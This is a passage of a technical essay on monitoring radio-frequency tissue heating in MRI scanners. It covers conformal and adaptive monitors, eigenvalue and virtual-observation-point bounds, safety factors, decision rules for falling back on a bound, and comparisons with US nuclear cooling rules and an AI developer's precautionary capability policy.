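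**Weighted versions** correct for a change in the mix of cases. They give the held-out cases the same weights as in the earlier reweighting of test results. The new patient also gets a weight, and if that weight is more than a fraction ε of the total, the method gives no finite limit.

In the earlier example, one of 23 bodies was obese, compared with 40% of the hospital's patients. The obese body has a weight of 9.2 and each of the others has a weight of 0.63, for a total of 23. A new obese patient adds another 9.2, which is 29% of the new total, so the method cannot give this patient any limit with a miss rate below 29%. For a patient who is not obese, the lowest possible miss rate is 2.7%.

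This is a useful warning that the data are too sparse, but the method requires a team to know the ratio between the two populations. Like reweighted test results, it also fails if the relation between input and heating has changed.

**Robust versions** widen the margin enough to cover any shift up to a stated size. The guarantee holds only if the real shift stays within that size, as Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. For local SAR, a team would have to assume the size of the shift, because it cannot compare predictions with true peaks in its patients.

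**Adaptive versions** need no such assumption because they learn from their misses. Lin and colleagues used one to predict collisions of simulated and small-scale race cars, and it kept its guarantee where other methods failed. After each prediction, it updates the miss rate δₜ that it uses to set the next margin:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

δ is the target rate and γ sets the step size. The error eₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers δₜ by 0.0095, which widens the next margin. A success raises δₜ by 0.0005, so one miss in 20 keeps the margin steady.

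The miss rate approaches the target over time even if the cases keep changing, but this can be slow. By the formula Lin and colleagues quote, a monitor that starts at 5% with these settings needs 9,600 cases before its miss rate is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target.

A car's monitor receives eₜ a moment later, once it is clear whether the car came too close to an obstacle, but a heating monitor never receives it. If a hospital recorded a success for every patient who left without an injury, the rule would raise δₜ by 0.0005 each time. After 100 such patients, δₜ would have doubled from 5% to 10%, and the margin would have shrunk without any evidence that the predictions were good.

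Tests that only raise an alarm have the same requirement. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, treat monitoring as a series of bets that the miss rate is too high. The bettor starts with 1 unit, and after each case the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where λ is the size of the bet, z is 1 for a miss and 0 for a success, and ε is now the highest acceptable miss rate. With λ = 2 and ε = 0.1, a miss multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a success by 0.8. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the wealth stays level on average, since 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. An alarm at a wealth of 10 has at most a 10% chance of ever being false, and three misses at the start would trigger it.

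Timans and colleagues tested the method on cases including satellite images that changed over several years and data from a ship's turbine as it wore down. The method needs the true answer after every decision. They suggest it could be extended to work without true answers, but no such version could detect a change in heating that leaves the inputs and predictions looking normal.

A hospital could obtain a partial substitute by simulating some of its patients after their scans, which would take about half an hour per head with Brink and colleagues' procedure. The simulated peaks could then supply z or eₜ. They might also show that the monitor underestimates heating in patients with unusual anatomy, but they would not expose an error that the new simulations share with the old ones.

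## How worst-case bounds are built

Engineers build a worst-case bound by deciding what could vary, such as the drive setting, the body or the position of the head, and restricting the power so that even the hottest case stays within the limit. They can use mathematics to cover every possible drive setting at once, but they rely on samples for bodies and positions.

For coils without a simulation, Steensma and colleagues use the strictest bound, which assumes that a single 10-gram piece of tissue absorbs all the power. For 8 watts, this gives 8 W / 0.01 kg = 800 W/kg. In the simulations they use for the prostate array, 8 watts with suitable phases gave an average peak of 2.3 W/kg, about 350 times less.

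### Every drive setting in one body

With a body model, the bound can use the Q-matrices. In the earlier two-channel example, the matrix at point A has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. Multiplying it by the in-phase setting (1, 1) gives (1.8, 1.8), which is the same pattern scaled by 1.8. Multiplying it by the opposite-phase setting (1, −1) gives (0.2, −0.2), which scales that pattern by 0.2. These two factors are the matrix's eigenvalues, and the two patterns are its eigenvectors.

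Every drive setting is a mixture of these two patterns, and the SAR at A is

SAR = 1.8 P₁ + 0.2 P₂

where P₁ is the power in the in-phase pattern, P₂ is the power in the opposite-phase pattern, and the two add up to the total power. The quarter-cycle setting divides its power of 2 equally, which gives 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0, as in the earlier table. SAR is highest when all the power is in the first pattern, and 1.8 × 2 = 3.6. Point B has the same eigenvalues with the patterns swapped, so 3.6 is the bound for both points.

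The same rule holds for any number of channels:

wᴴQw ≤ λ × total power

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of Q. Software finds λ at every point in the body and keeps the highest. The result covers all drive settings, including those that nobody has simulated, but only for that body, in that position, with those tissue properties.

This bound can be far above the actual heating. *Real‐time assessment of potential peak local specific absorption rate value* (Meliadò, Sbrizzi and colleagues, 2020) tried a million random drive settings on each of three eight-channel arrays. For a head array of dipole antennas, the bound was 2.8 W/kg per watt of input, while the actual peaks ranged from 0.3 to 2.3 W/kg and averaged about 0.8. The bound was on average 272% too high.

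The hottest pattern may also be one the scanner cannot produce. *Towards an integrated neonatal brain and cardiac examination capability at 7 T* notes that the eigenvalue bound may require all the power to go into a single channel, while each channel has its own power limit, so it also calculates the worst case with the power spread equally among the channels.

### Known strengths, unknown phases

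A scanner that measures the strength of each channel can use a tighter bound, even if its phase readings may be wrong. Phases are harder to monitor than strengths because they depend on cable lengths and on how the patient's body loads the coil. Some older scanners measure only strengths.

In the two-channel example, let the strengths be s₁ and s₂. The SAR at A is then

s₁² + s₂² + 1.6 s₁s₂ cos φ

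where φ is the phase difference between the channels. The cosine is at most 1. If 90% of a total power of 2 goes through the first channel, then s₁² = 1.8, s₂² = 0.2 and s₁s₂ = 0.6, so the SAR cannot exceed 2 + 1.6 × 0.6 = 2.96. The eigenvalue bound would still be 3.6.

With more channels, there may be no single set of phases that brings every cosine to 1. Meliadò and colleagues search for the worst phases at each point by repeatedly resetting each channel's phase to line up with the others. For the dipole head array, this reduced the average overestimation from 272% to about 174%. The remaining overestimation comes from not knowing the phases, so a better calculation could not remove it.

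The search never gave a value below the actual peak in their tests, but they could not prove that it always finds the maximum. Setting every cosine to 1 avoids this problem because the true value cannot exceed the result. On the same arrays, this bound was only 0.1% to 0.4% above the search result on average, and at most 8% above.

### Compressing millions of matrices

If the scanner knows both strengths and phases, it can calculate the SAR at every point for the drive setting in use. A body model has too many points for this, so engineers replace its Q-matrices with a much smaller set called virtual observation points. A simple version of the method works as follows:

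1. Take the Q-matrix with the largest eigenvalue.
2. Add a small allowance to each of its diagonal entries. This raises its SAR by the allowance times the total power, whatever the drive setting.
3. Call the raised matrix V, and discard every matrix Q for which V − Q has no negative eigenvalue. V gives at least as much SAR as each of these for any drive setting.
4. Repeat with the matrices that are left, until none remain.

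The highest SAR among the virtual observation points is never below the highest SAR in the original set. With a 5% allowance, *Effect of subject‐specific head morphometry on specific absorption rate estimates* reduced 19.7 million matrices to between 79 and 280, depending on the head.

The 5% allowance is a percentage of the worst case over all drive settings, so it can be a much larger share of the actual peak. In the two-channel example, the allowance is 5% of 3.6, or 0.18. It raises the in-phase peak from 3.6 to 3.78 (5%) and the quarter-cycle peak from 2.0 to 2.18 (9%). In a larger array, if a good drive setting had a true peak one-fiftieth of the worst case, the overestimate could reach 250%. Fiedler and colleagues report that overestimates of several hundred percent occur easily.

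A smaller allowance leaves more matrices to check. Fiedler and colleagues compared how evenly a 32-channel body array at 7 tesla could excite a slice of the abdomen under the same SAR limit. The excitation error was 73% with 20 virtual observation points, 35% with 614, and 31% with 1,540.

The real-time supervisor built by Fiedler and colleagues can handle up to 165,000 points for 32 channels, compared with 1,450 for a direct calculation on the same graphics processor. The direct calculation applies every matrix to every sample of the radio signal, and each 4.19-millisecond block contains 8,192 samples. The supervisor instead multiplies the channel signals together in pairs, averages these products over the block, and then combines the averages with each matrix once. This gives the same answer because SAR depends on the channel signals only through these products.

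Another way to reduce the overestimate is to make the allowance smaller at drive settings that cause little heating. *Local SAR compression with overestimation control to reduce maximum relative SAR overestimation* reports about 20% fewer points for the same maximum relative overestimate, but a larger absolute overestimate when the actual SAR is high.

Pulse designers also use these compressed sets. In *Optimization of a Locally Shielded 16-Channel Transmit Array for Human Brain MRI* (2026), software optimised pulses for a 10.5-tesla scanner while keeping peak local SAR, calculated from virtual observation points, within 10 W/kg.

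### Adding bodies and positions

To cover several bodies, engineers put all their Q-matrices into one list before compressing it. The resulting bound is the highest peak in any listed body at the current drive setting. *Time‐Division Multiplexing for Parallel Transmission at Ultra‐High Field With Limited RF Channels* describes a set built from a male and a female model. The coil has two rows of elements, and eight channels switch between them during the scan. The scanner's monitoring software accepts only one fixed set of matrices, so the team treated the two rows as different bodies and compressed the matrices for all four combinations of body and row into 80 virtual observation points.

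The compression guarantees that the bound holds at any drive setting, but only for the listed bodies, and the next patient is not on the list. In *A high-resolution pediatric female whole-body numerical model*, the peak local SAR was 23% higher in a model of a young boy than in one of a girl, so a bound built only from the girl's model would have been too low for the boy.

When a bound is based on only a few body models, the margin added to cover other people may be a matter of judgement. *Impact of number of channels on RF shimming at 3T* describes a safety check based on a model of one large man in one position. Because the result was unlikely to be accurate for other bodies or positions, the team capped the estimated SAR at 10% of the legal limit, a tenfold margin for error.

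The same list can also include positions. According to Blanter and colleagues, MRI scanners in practice use fixed safety models that include bodies at all possible positions. The bound stays the same wherever the patient lies, so even a well-centred patient is scanned under a bound that covers positions other patients might take up. As in Kopanoglu's comparison, adding positions reduces the underestimates but enlarges the overestimates.

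### A limit that one case in a thousand exceeds

The highest value in a library depends heavily on its most extreme body, and it tends to rise as the library grows. A population limit, such as the 3.8 W/kg bound for the prostate array, uses a percentile instead, which the researchers read off a smooth curve fitted to the simulated peaks. Meliadò and colleagues give four such limits:

| Drive settings | Input power | Limit exceeded in 0.1% of cases (W/kg) |
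|---|---|---|
| Equal strengths, random phases | 8 W in total | 3.8 |
| Equal strengths, phases suited to the prostate | 8 W in total | 3.2 |
| Random strengths and phases | At most 1 W per channel | 2.6 |
| Random strengths and phases | 8 W in total | 6.8 |

At a total of 8 watts, the limit rises from 3.8 to 6.8 W/kg when the channels' strengths vary as well as their phases, because much of the power can then go into a few channels. If a hospital used the 3.8 W/kg limit while its software also varied the strengths, it could underestimate the peak far more often than once in 1,000 cases.

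The same problem arises if a limit assumes phases suited to the prostate but the scanner does not reliably use them. Steensma and colleagues therefore calculated a second power limit for the array that holds for any phases. This limit was 2.7 watts per channel instead of 4.5.

A population limit is still a bound because it applies to every patient without individual predictions, but it is designed to allow some underestimates.

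### What a safety factor of 192% contains

Most bounds in use combine a strict calculation with a statistical factor. A clear example comes from Haluptzok, Lagore and colleagues (2025), in *A shielded 32‐channel body transceiver array with integrated electronics for 7 T*. They calculated the Q-matrices for Duke, a standard model of an adult man, with the array over his pelvis, kidneys or heart. For the pelvis, they allowed for three errors:

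- **Modelling, 31%.** The simulated magnetic field in a phantom differed from the measured one by more than this at only 0.1% of points.
- **Power monitoring, 15%.** This figure came from the manufacturer.
- **Differences between people, 85%.** This figure came from an earlier study.

They report a final safety factor of 192%, which means multiplying every Q-matrix by 1.92. The square-root rule that Steensma and colleagues use gives the same figure:

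1 + √(0.31² + 0.15² + 0.85²) = 1.92

Plain addition would give 1 + 0.31 + 0.15 + 0.85 = 2.31, and multiplying the separate factors would give 2.79. The same comparison for all three organs is:

| Organ | Differences between people | Root of summed squares | Plain addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvis | 85% | 1.92 | 2.31 | 2.79 |
| Kidneys | 121% | 2.26 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Heart | 141% | 2.45 | 2.87 | 3.63 |

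The first column of factors matches the values Haluptzok and colleagues report. For the pelvis, plain addition would have reduced the permitted power by 17%, and multiplication would have reduced it by 31%.

Steensma and colleagues defend the rule's assumption that the errors are independent by arguing that their causes are unrelated. For instance, an error in simulating a capacitor does not depend on the next patient's shape.

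But some causes affect more than one error. Haluptzok and colleagues warn that resting an arm on top of a coil element can change the element's electrical behaviour enough to invalidate the safety factor and make power monitoring less reliable. In their test on a volunteer, moving the arms from the sides to the top of the array changed the reflected power by up to 29% in an older, unshielded array, but by only 3% in the new one, which has a copper shield. The independence assumption is therefore easier to defend for the shielded array.

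Reflected power also affects the monitoring directly. The scanner measures each channel's drive with a directional coupler, a device that samples the signal travelling towards the coil. *On the measurement errors in SAR supervision introduced by directional couplers* explains that the measured drive differs from the actual one because some of the signal coming back from the coil leaks into the measurement. If the leakage made every reading 5% too low, the calculated SAR would be about 10% too low, even with perfect Q-matrices.

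The three percentages also measure different things. The 31% is a percentile over points in a phantom, and the 15% is a manufacturer's tolerance. The figure for differences between people has no fixed definition. For their prostate array, Steensma and colleagues compared the 99.9% population limit of 3.2 W/kg with the average of 2.3 and got 39%. For a head array at 10.5 tesla, they had only four bodies, so they compared the highest peak with the lowest and got 27%. The published figures are therefore not enough to calculate the probability that a patient's true peak exceeds 1.92 times the estimate.

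Haluptzok and colleagues checked the coil model against the magnetic field alone, but did not double the safety factor as Steensma and colleagues do in that situation. Doubling would have raised it from 1.92 to 3.83 and halved the permitted power. Both choices are allowed, because Steensma and colleagues leave the size of this extra margin to individual sites and regulators.

After applying the factor of 1.92, Haluptzok and colleagues compressed the pelvis matrices into 136 virtual observation points with a 10% allowance. The scanner then applies a bound that is strict for every drive setting in the Duke body model. Whether the bound holds for anyone else depends on the factor, which rests on a statistical judgement.

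Differences between people account for most of that factor. A perfect coil model would lower it only from 1.92 to 1.86, while perfect knowledge of the patient's body would lower it to 1.34, which would permit 43% more power for the pelvis and 83% more for the heart. For the prostate array, by contrast, modelling error was the largest part.

### What it costs to cover every position

Blanter and colleagues estimated how much imaging performance a scanner loses when its bound has to cover head movement. Multiplying every estimate from the old matrices by 2.14, their worst underestimation ratio, removes all the underestimates among the test cases. But when a movement lowers the peak, the factor enlarges an existing overestimate. In the worst case, the corrected estimate was 4.8 times the true peak, so the scanner could use only 21% of the power the limit allowed.

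The networks' predictions needed a factor of only 1.3. With that factor, the worst overestimate was less than 1.5-fold, which left more than 68% of the power in every case.

Both percentages describe the worst case, and most pulses and positions would lose less. At 21%, the operator could spread the pulses over nearly five times as long, because the legal limit applies to an average over time. The operator could instead use weaker pulses. The magnetic field grows with the square root of the power, so 21% of the power produces 46% of the field.

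Blanter and colleagues used the 2.14-fold factor to imitate a safety model that includes all the positions they simulated. A real model of that kind would restrict power somewhat less, because it would compare the positions separately for each pulse. A pulse whose peak rose by only 20% at the worst position would need a factor of 1.2, and no pulse would need more than 2.14, the largest rise in the tests. With exact matrices, such a model would therefore leave at least 21% of the power, and probably more. More power can be lost in other conditions, since Kopanoglu's model with 161 positions overestimated the peak by up to 11-fold.

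Blanter and colleagues used the same cases, all from one simulated body, to set both factors and to calculate the performance, so a new body, pulse or position could exceed either factor.

A hospital would also have to allow for errors in the starting model of the patient, which the study assumed to be perfect. This would narrow the gap between the two approaches if the errors are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that modelling adds an error of 50% and differences between people add 40%. The square-root rule then raises the factor for the old matrices from 2.14 to 2.31 and the factor for the networks from 1.3 to 1.71. Based on these factors alone, the networks' advantage in permitted power falls from 65% to 35%.

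## When the bound should replace the prediction

Using 35% or 65% more power is worthwhile only if the monitor rarely underestimates the heating. The choice between the prediction and the bound therefore depends on how much more power the prediction allows, how much harm an underestimate would do, and how frequent underestimates could still be, given the test results.

### Gain, harm and failure rate

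Let G be the average gain per patient from using the prediction instead of the bound, such as a shorter scan or a sharper image. Let H be the average harm when the prediction fails, in the same units, and p the share of patients for whom it fails. A failure is again an underestimate larger than a tolerance the team chose in advance. The prediction does more good than harm if

G > p × H

The team doesn't know p, so it uses the highest value consistent with its test results. If the harm is 100 times the gain, this value has to be below 1%. By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 independent cases without a failure.

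| Harm divided by gain | Failure rate must be below | Independent cases needed, none failing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 29 |
| 20 | 5% | 59 |
| 100 | 1% | 299 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 3 million |

A clean test on 23 bodies, the size of Meliadò and colleagues' library, would justify using the prediction only if the harm is less than about eight times the gain. With ten bodies the limit falls to about four times the gain, and with one body it is barely more than the gain itself.

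Comparing minutes of scanning with burnt tissue requires a value judgement that no test can supply. H is also an average over all failures, many of which may do no damage. Suppose an injury is 5,000 times as bad as the gain G is good. If one failure in 50 injures someone, H is 100 times G and the team needs 299 bodies. If one in five does, H is 1,000 times G and the team needs 2,995. Nobody has measured this fraction for local SAR, so the team has to argue for a value.

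Using the upper limit on the failure rate is cautious, and someone could reasonably object to it. If every value of p is assumed to be equally likely at the start, the expected failure rate after n clean cases is 1/(n + 2). That falls below 1% after 99 cases, a third of the number the rule requires. However, this result depends on the starting assumption. A hospital could correct an overly optimistic assumption if failures soon became visible, but overheating deep in the brain may never become visible, which is a good reason to use the upper limit.

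The rule should also apply to each group of patients separately. Everyone benefits from the shorter scans, but the failures may harm only people of one build.

### Six reasons to fall back on the bound

**The case lies outside the tested range.** If a team has tested no patients of a certain kind, its tests cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 100% for them, so the gain from using the prediction would have to exceed the harm itself. Neither Brink and colleagues nor Blanter and colleagues tested their networks on patients with metal implants. The bound can replace the prediction only if it covers these patients. A bound built from bodies without implants does not, so the hospital would need a stricter bound or would have to refuse the scan.

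A software update can also take every patient outside the tested range. Terrosi and colleagues warn against measuring a car's safety monitor once and reusing the result after the controller has changed. In an invented example, the controller causes one hazardous situation per 1,000 kilometres, and the monitor prevents 99% of the crashes that would follow, which leaves one crash per 100,000 kilometres. If retraining halves the hazardous situations but the monitor then prevents only 97% of the crashes, the rate rises to 1.5 crashes per 100,000 kilometres. After an update to the pulse-design software, a hospital should go back to the bound until someone has repeated the tests.

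**An input check fails.** A B1+ map may have a blank region because a channel has failed, or the camera that tracks the patient's head may lose sight of it. The network still produces a plausible SAR map from faulty inputs. It was tested on complete inputs, so those tests don't measure its failure rate on faulty ones. Repeating the measurement often takes little effort, and the scanner can use the bound until it has a valid measurement.

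**The predictor is too weak to shrink the margin much.** In the earlier bell-curve example, a predictor with a correlation of 0.5 would let the scanner use only about 7% more power for an average patient. In return, the hospital would have to maintain a neural network, repeat a test after each update and accept a new way for the scanner to fail. If each patient also has to wait half an hour for a personal model, the net gain may be negative.

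The bound should replace the prediction when too few independent cases support the claimed failure rate. Testing the same bodies at more drive settings doesn't add independent cases. The team can widen its margin so that fewer cases fail, but this also reduces the gain. To show a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the team needs 299 independent cases if none fail and 473 if one does.

If nobody has checked the simulation, it may contain an error that more test bodies will not reveal because all the simulations share it. A bound may contain the same error. Most bounds for parallel transmission use Q-matrices from the same field solver, coil model and table of tissue properties as the networks' training data, so replacing a network's prediction with one of these bounds does not protect against a mistake in the solver, model or table.

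The fallback has to be a bound that doesn't depend on the simulation, such as the strictest one that Steensma and colleagues use. For their prostate array, that bound allows 1/180 of the power allowed by the simulation they had checked by thermometry. Few useful scans are possible at such low power, so in practice this condition is a reason to test the coil in a phantom before scanning anyone.

**The harm is irreversible.** A team can accept a few early failures while it learns how good the monitor is if people can notice and repair the harm, but dead tissue does not grow back. The rule partly accounts for this through H, but for a very large H the table requires millions of cases, more than any team could collect. The case for safety then has to rest mostly on a bound or a physical argument.

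It is also safer for a hospital to start with the bound while evidence about the prediction is still being collected. The hospital loses some scanning time but can switch to the prediction if the evidence supports it, whereas it cannot undo injuries that result from relying on a prediction that later proves unreliable.

### Handing over during operation

A scanner can choose between the prediction and the bound for each patient, or even during a scan. Before the first pulse, software checks whether the patient's size, the head position, the drive settings and the measured maps are within the range covered by the tests. If they all are, the supervisor compares the prediction plus its margin with the legal limit; otherwise, it applies the bound. If the head moves out of the tested range during the scan, the pulses already planned may exceed what the bound allows, so the scanner has to pause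 and then weaken them or space them out.

How much it helps to replace the prediction with the bound depends on how many unfamiliar cases the check catches. Suppose 5% of patients are unlike any in the tests, and the monitor fails on 20% of them and 0.5% of the others.

| Share of unfamiliar patients caught | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 0.7% |

If the rule requires a rate below 1%, the check has to catch about half of the unfamiliar patients. This is hard to prove, because a team with a good sample of unfamiliar patients would have used it to test the monitor.

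Many checks are therefore learned from artificial cases. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for a network that reads speed-limit signs for a car. The correct reading of each sign isn't available while the car is driving, so the network's error rate can't be measured then. The team added haze and blur to 4,110 pictures of signs, using five levels of each, including none. This gave 25 versions of every picture, or 102,750 images.

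They ran the sign reader on each version and assigned the version a safety level based on the reader's accuracy. If accuracy was at least 70%, the car could drive normally (15 versions). Between 40% and 70% it would have a lower top speed (7 versions), and below 40% it would stop or hand over to a person (3 versions). They then trained a second network to recognise the level from a single image. It was right for 92% of the test images, compared with 60% for answering "normal" every time.

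The 92% figure measures how well the check recognizes haze and blur, the same two faults the team used in training. It might miss graffiti, snow or a cracked lens. The team also shuffled the images before dividing them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph probably appear in both. Every image has the label of its whole set, so an image marked "normal" may come from a set in which the sign reader gets up to 30% of the signs wrong, and the check does not identify which ones. Even on undamaged images, the sign reader misreads about 2% of signs.

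Vardal and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms could lead people to ignore such a check or switch it off. For a stream of images, they suggest warning only after several high-risk images. In a scanner, this would delay the handover to the bound while the tissue warmed. But the limits on local SAR apply to six-minute averages, so a delay of a second or two would matter little unless the heating were extreme.

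### When the networks agree and are wrong

Another way to detect unfamiliar cases is to train several networks on the same data and see whether they agree. Their outputs should be similar where the data had plenty of examples and differ where it had few or none. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy used this method in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) for robots that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the results of each possible action.

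Their example of the danger is a simulated car that has to avoid two areas, one of which is never entered in the training data. When the world model predicts a trip into that area, the imagined car enters it and then jumps to a safe place elsewhere. A check of the predicted situation alone would miss the error, because the safe place is familiar. The team instead measures how much the networks disagree about the step from one situation to the next. They take the total uncertainty of the combined predictions and subtract the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions. This removes ordinary noise, on which the networks can agree, and leaves the uncertainty due to missing training data.

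When the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the system treats the situation as a failure it must avoid. A fallback controller takes over if the robot's planned action would lead too close to any failure, known or unfamiliar. In simulation and with a real robot arm, including a game of Jenga in which an operator removes blocks from a tower, the system avoided failures that its training data covered poorly.

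Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, using held-out examples of familiar steps. If they choose a 5% false-alarm rate, at least 95% of familiar steps are guaranteed to pass. They had no labelled examples of unfamiliar steps, so the method doesn't guarantee what share of those the check will catch, and that share determines the failure rate in the table above.

Networks trained on the same wrong answers can also agree with each other. If every training simulation set the conductivity of white matter too low, ten networks that predict heating would all underestimate it by a similar amount, and their disagreement would stay small.

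Checking each input separately misses unusual combinations. If a team had tested large heads only at the centre of the coil and small heads only off centre, a large head off centre would pass both the size check and the position check, though nobody had tested that combination.

The fallback that takes over after an alarm may share the errors of the model it replaces. Seo and colleagues trained their fallback controller in the world model whose errors it is meant to avoid, although they penalised steps with high uncertainty. A scanner's bound at least does not depend on the network whose prediction it replaces.

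A monitor can also become more cautious by degrees. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes one for systems such as an aircraft landing on a runway with vehicles nearby. It uses a hidden Markov model, which represents a system whose state can be observed only through noisy signals. Each probability of moving from one state to another is a range instead of a single number. In an invented example, a truck has a 2% to 10% chance of driving onto the runway in the next few seconds. The monitor reports the highest collision risk among all the models that fit the ranges. With more data, the truck's range might narrow to between 4% and 6%, and the reported risk would fall.

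This bound is the worst case over a set learned from data. Skurka and colleagues prove that it never falls below the estimate an ideal monitor would make from the same noisy signals, provided the true probabilities lie inside the ranges. Meliadò and colleagues apply the same idea to heating by taking the highest peak among the five most similar bodies, but they don't provide an equivalent proof.

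### How reactor regulators choose

US nuclear regulators have had to choose between prediction and bound for half a century. If a large pipe in a reactor breaks, the cooling water escapes, and an emergency system has to keep the fuel from overheating. Operators can't test that system by breaking the main pipe of a working plant, so they calculate what would happen. The rule, 10 CFR 50.46, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems*, limits the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C).

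An operator can calculate that temperature in two ways. One is to follow Appendix K, a prescribed calculation with cautious assumptions built in. The other is a best estimate, which uses a realistic model that the operator has compared with experiments. An operator who uses a best estimate must also estimate the model's uncertainty and show a high probability that the result stays within the limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission confirms that 95% counts as high in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule it proposed in July 2026.

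A 5% chance of exceeding the limit is higher than the 1% in the worked example, but it applies only if a pipe breaks. If, for illustration, a pipe broke once in 100,000 years of operation, the limit would be exceeded once in 2 million years. Tissue heating occurs in every MRI scan, so the risk is not reduced by the rarity of a triggering event.

The evidence for a best estimate is also easier to collect, because running a simulation 59 times is far easier than producing 59 body models in a hospital. Each run uses randomly chosen values for the uncertain inputs. By the zero-failure formula, 59 runs without a failure support, with 95% confidence, the claim that at least 95% of such runs would succeed. Like the tests of a heating monitor, these runs cannot reveal an error in the simulation itself, so the rule also requires comparison with experiments.

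The original 1974 rule required the cautious bound, and the NRC added the best estimate in 1988. It explained in the Federal Register (1988) that large margins had served the public well when nobody knew much about how the cooling would perform. Years of research had since shown that actual temperatures would be much lower than the prescribed method gave. A smaller change followed in 2000. Appendix K had required operators to assume 102% of the licensed power to allow for measurement error. NRC's *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50* gives the case for reducing this 2% at plants with more accurate flow meters.

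In 1988 the NRC gave operators the choice of a realistic analysis and promised that they could keep using the old method, Appendix K, permanently. It noted in its 2000 rule that most evaluations still followed Appendix K. Some operators had told the NRC that a realistic analysis would bring them no economic benefit, so for them G was too small to justify switching, whatever the failure rate.

The rules on errors would also suit heating monitors. An operator must report a mistake in its model within 30 days of finding it if the mistake changes the calculated peak by more than 50 °F (about 28 °C). The sizes of smaller mistakes are added together regardless of direction, so one that raises the peak by 40 °F and one that lowers it by 40 °F count as 80 °F. The reason, according to the Federal Register, is that a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model. A hospital that found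 its monitor's estimates far too high for some patients should likewise doubt the whole monitor, even though the error itself is harmless.

The NRC can restrict a reactor's operation if the cooling analysis doesn't meet the rules. The 2026 proposal lists possible grounds, including too little data to assess the model's uncertainty, use of the model outside the range of its data, and the discovery of effects unknown when the agency approved the model. The NRC adds that such a finding would mean nobody can rely on the analysis to show that the cooling is adequate, but not necessarily that the cooling is inadequate.

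The proposal would let operators use a best estimate for the largest breaks without accounting for its uncertainty, because the NRC now considers such breaks too rare to belong among the events a plant must be designed for. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, on removing "unnecessary conservatism". Under the decision rule, a rare event justifies weaker evidence because the harm is multiplied by its probability. The argument then depends on how well anyone knows the frequency of such a rare event. At a meeting in August 2026, the NRC estimated that the final rule would come in December 2026.

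Part of the NRC's proposal would again rely on a bound, letting operators argue that the core stays coolable even if some fuel fragments escape from their tubes. The NRC says simple bounding calculations may be possible now, but the models and tests needed for a detailed analysis do not yet exist.

### Implants and AI models

The wires of a pacemaker or similar implant can pick up an MRI scanner's radio waves and heat the tissue at their tips. The 2018 edition of ISO/TS 10974, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, gives manufacturers four tiers for assessing this heating. The lowest tier requires little modelling, but the manufacturer has to assume a field about as strong as any the device could meet in the body. Higher tiers allow more realistic fields, such as those along the wire's actual route, but require more detailed simulation and more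 evidence that the simulation is right. The manufacturer can stop at the lowest tier if the device passes, and a device that fails there may still pass with better modelling, without any change to its design.

AI developers have no agreed calculation of this kind, but OpenAI has used a similar default. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires stricter safeguards for models that reach its High capability level. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High as a precaution. It took the same approach to cybersecurity in 2026.

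OpenAI replaced an uncertain estimate of capability with the assumption that the capability was there, which is how a bound works. But the assumption isn't quantified, and OpenAI itself decides when its tests leave enough doubt to justify it, whereas a reactor operator has to satisfy an outside regulator.

### The harm that bounds do

Cautious limits can also harm patients, and people who favour prediction can fairly say that safety rules tend to overlook those patients. In the worst case, a five-minute scan at the full legal limit would take about 24 minutes with Blanter and colleagues' fixed factor, compared with a little over seven with their networks. Patients in pain, small children and people with claustrophobia may not be able to lie still that long, and movement blurs the image. If the hospital shortens the scan instead, the image may be too poor to show a small tumour, and the harm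 from missing it can be as irreversible as a burn. A patient with an implant may get no scan at all.

In 1988, the NRC argued that large margins use up money that would do more for safety elsewhere, in reply to a commenter who saw nothing wrong with them. It also thought that unrealistic calculations could lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures.

Bounds can fail as well. Kopanoglu's bound for a centred head underestimated the peak by a factor of 4.2, and by more in some slice directions, when the head was off centre. Appendix K, though cautious, listed the Dougall–Rohsenow heat-transfer formula as acceptable, and later research found that it overestimated cooling under certain conditions. The NRC removed the formula from the list but let operators who already used it continue, because comparisons with its own best-estimate programs showed that the calculation as a whole was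 still very cautious. The agency could judge the bound only because it had these good predictions. The permission ends if later changes to an operator's model lower the calculated peak temperature by 50 °F or more.

The decision rule can account for both objections, because G includes any harm the bound does. If the bound makes one scan in 100 useless, and a useless scan is on average a fifth as bad as a failed prediction, G is 0.2% of H and the team needs 1,497 clean cases. If the bound makes one scan in ten useless, G is 2% of H and 149 cases are enough. People who complain about cautious limits are often arguing that somebody has underestimated G, and they may be right. They can support their case by counting the scans that hospitals lengthen, repeat or refuse.

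If the bound fails for a share q of patients, the comparison becomes

G > (p − q) × H

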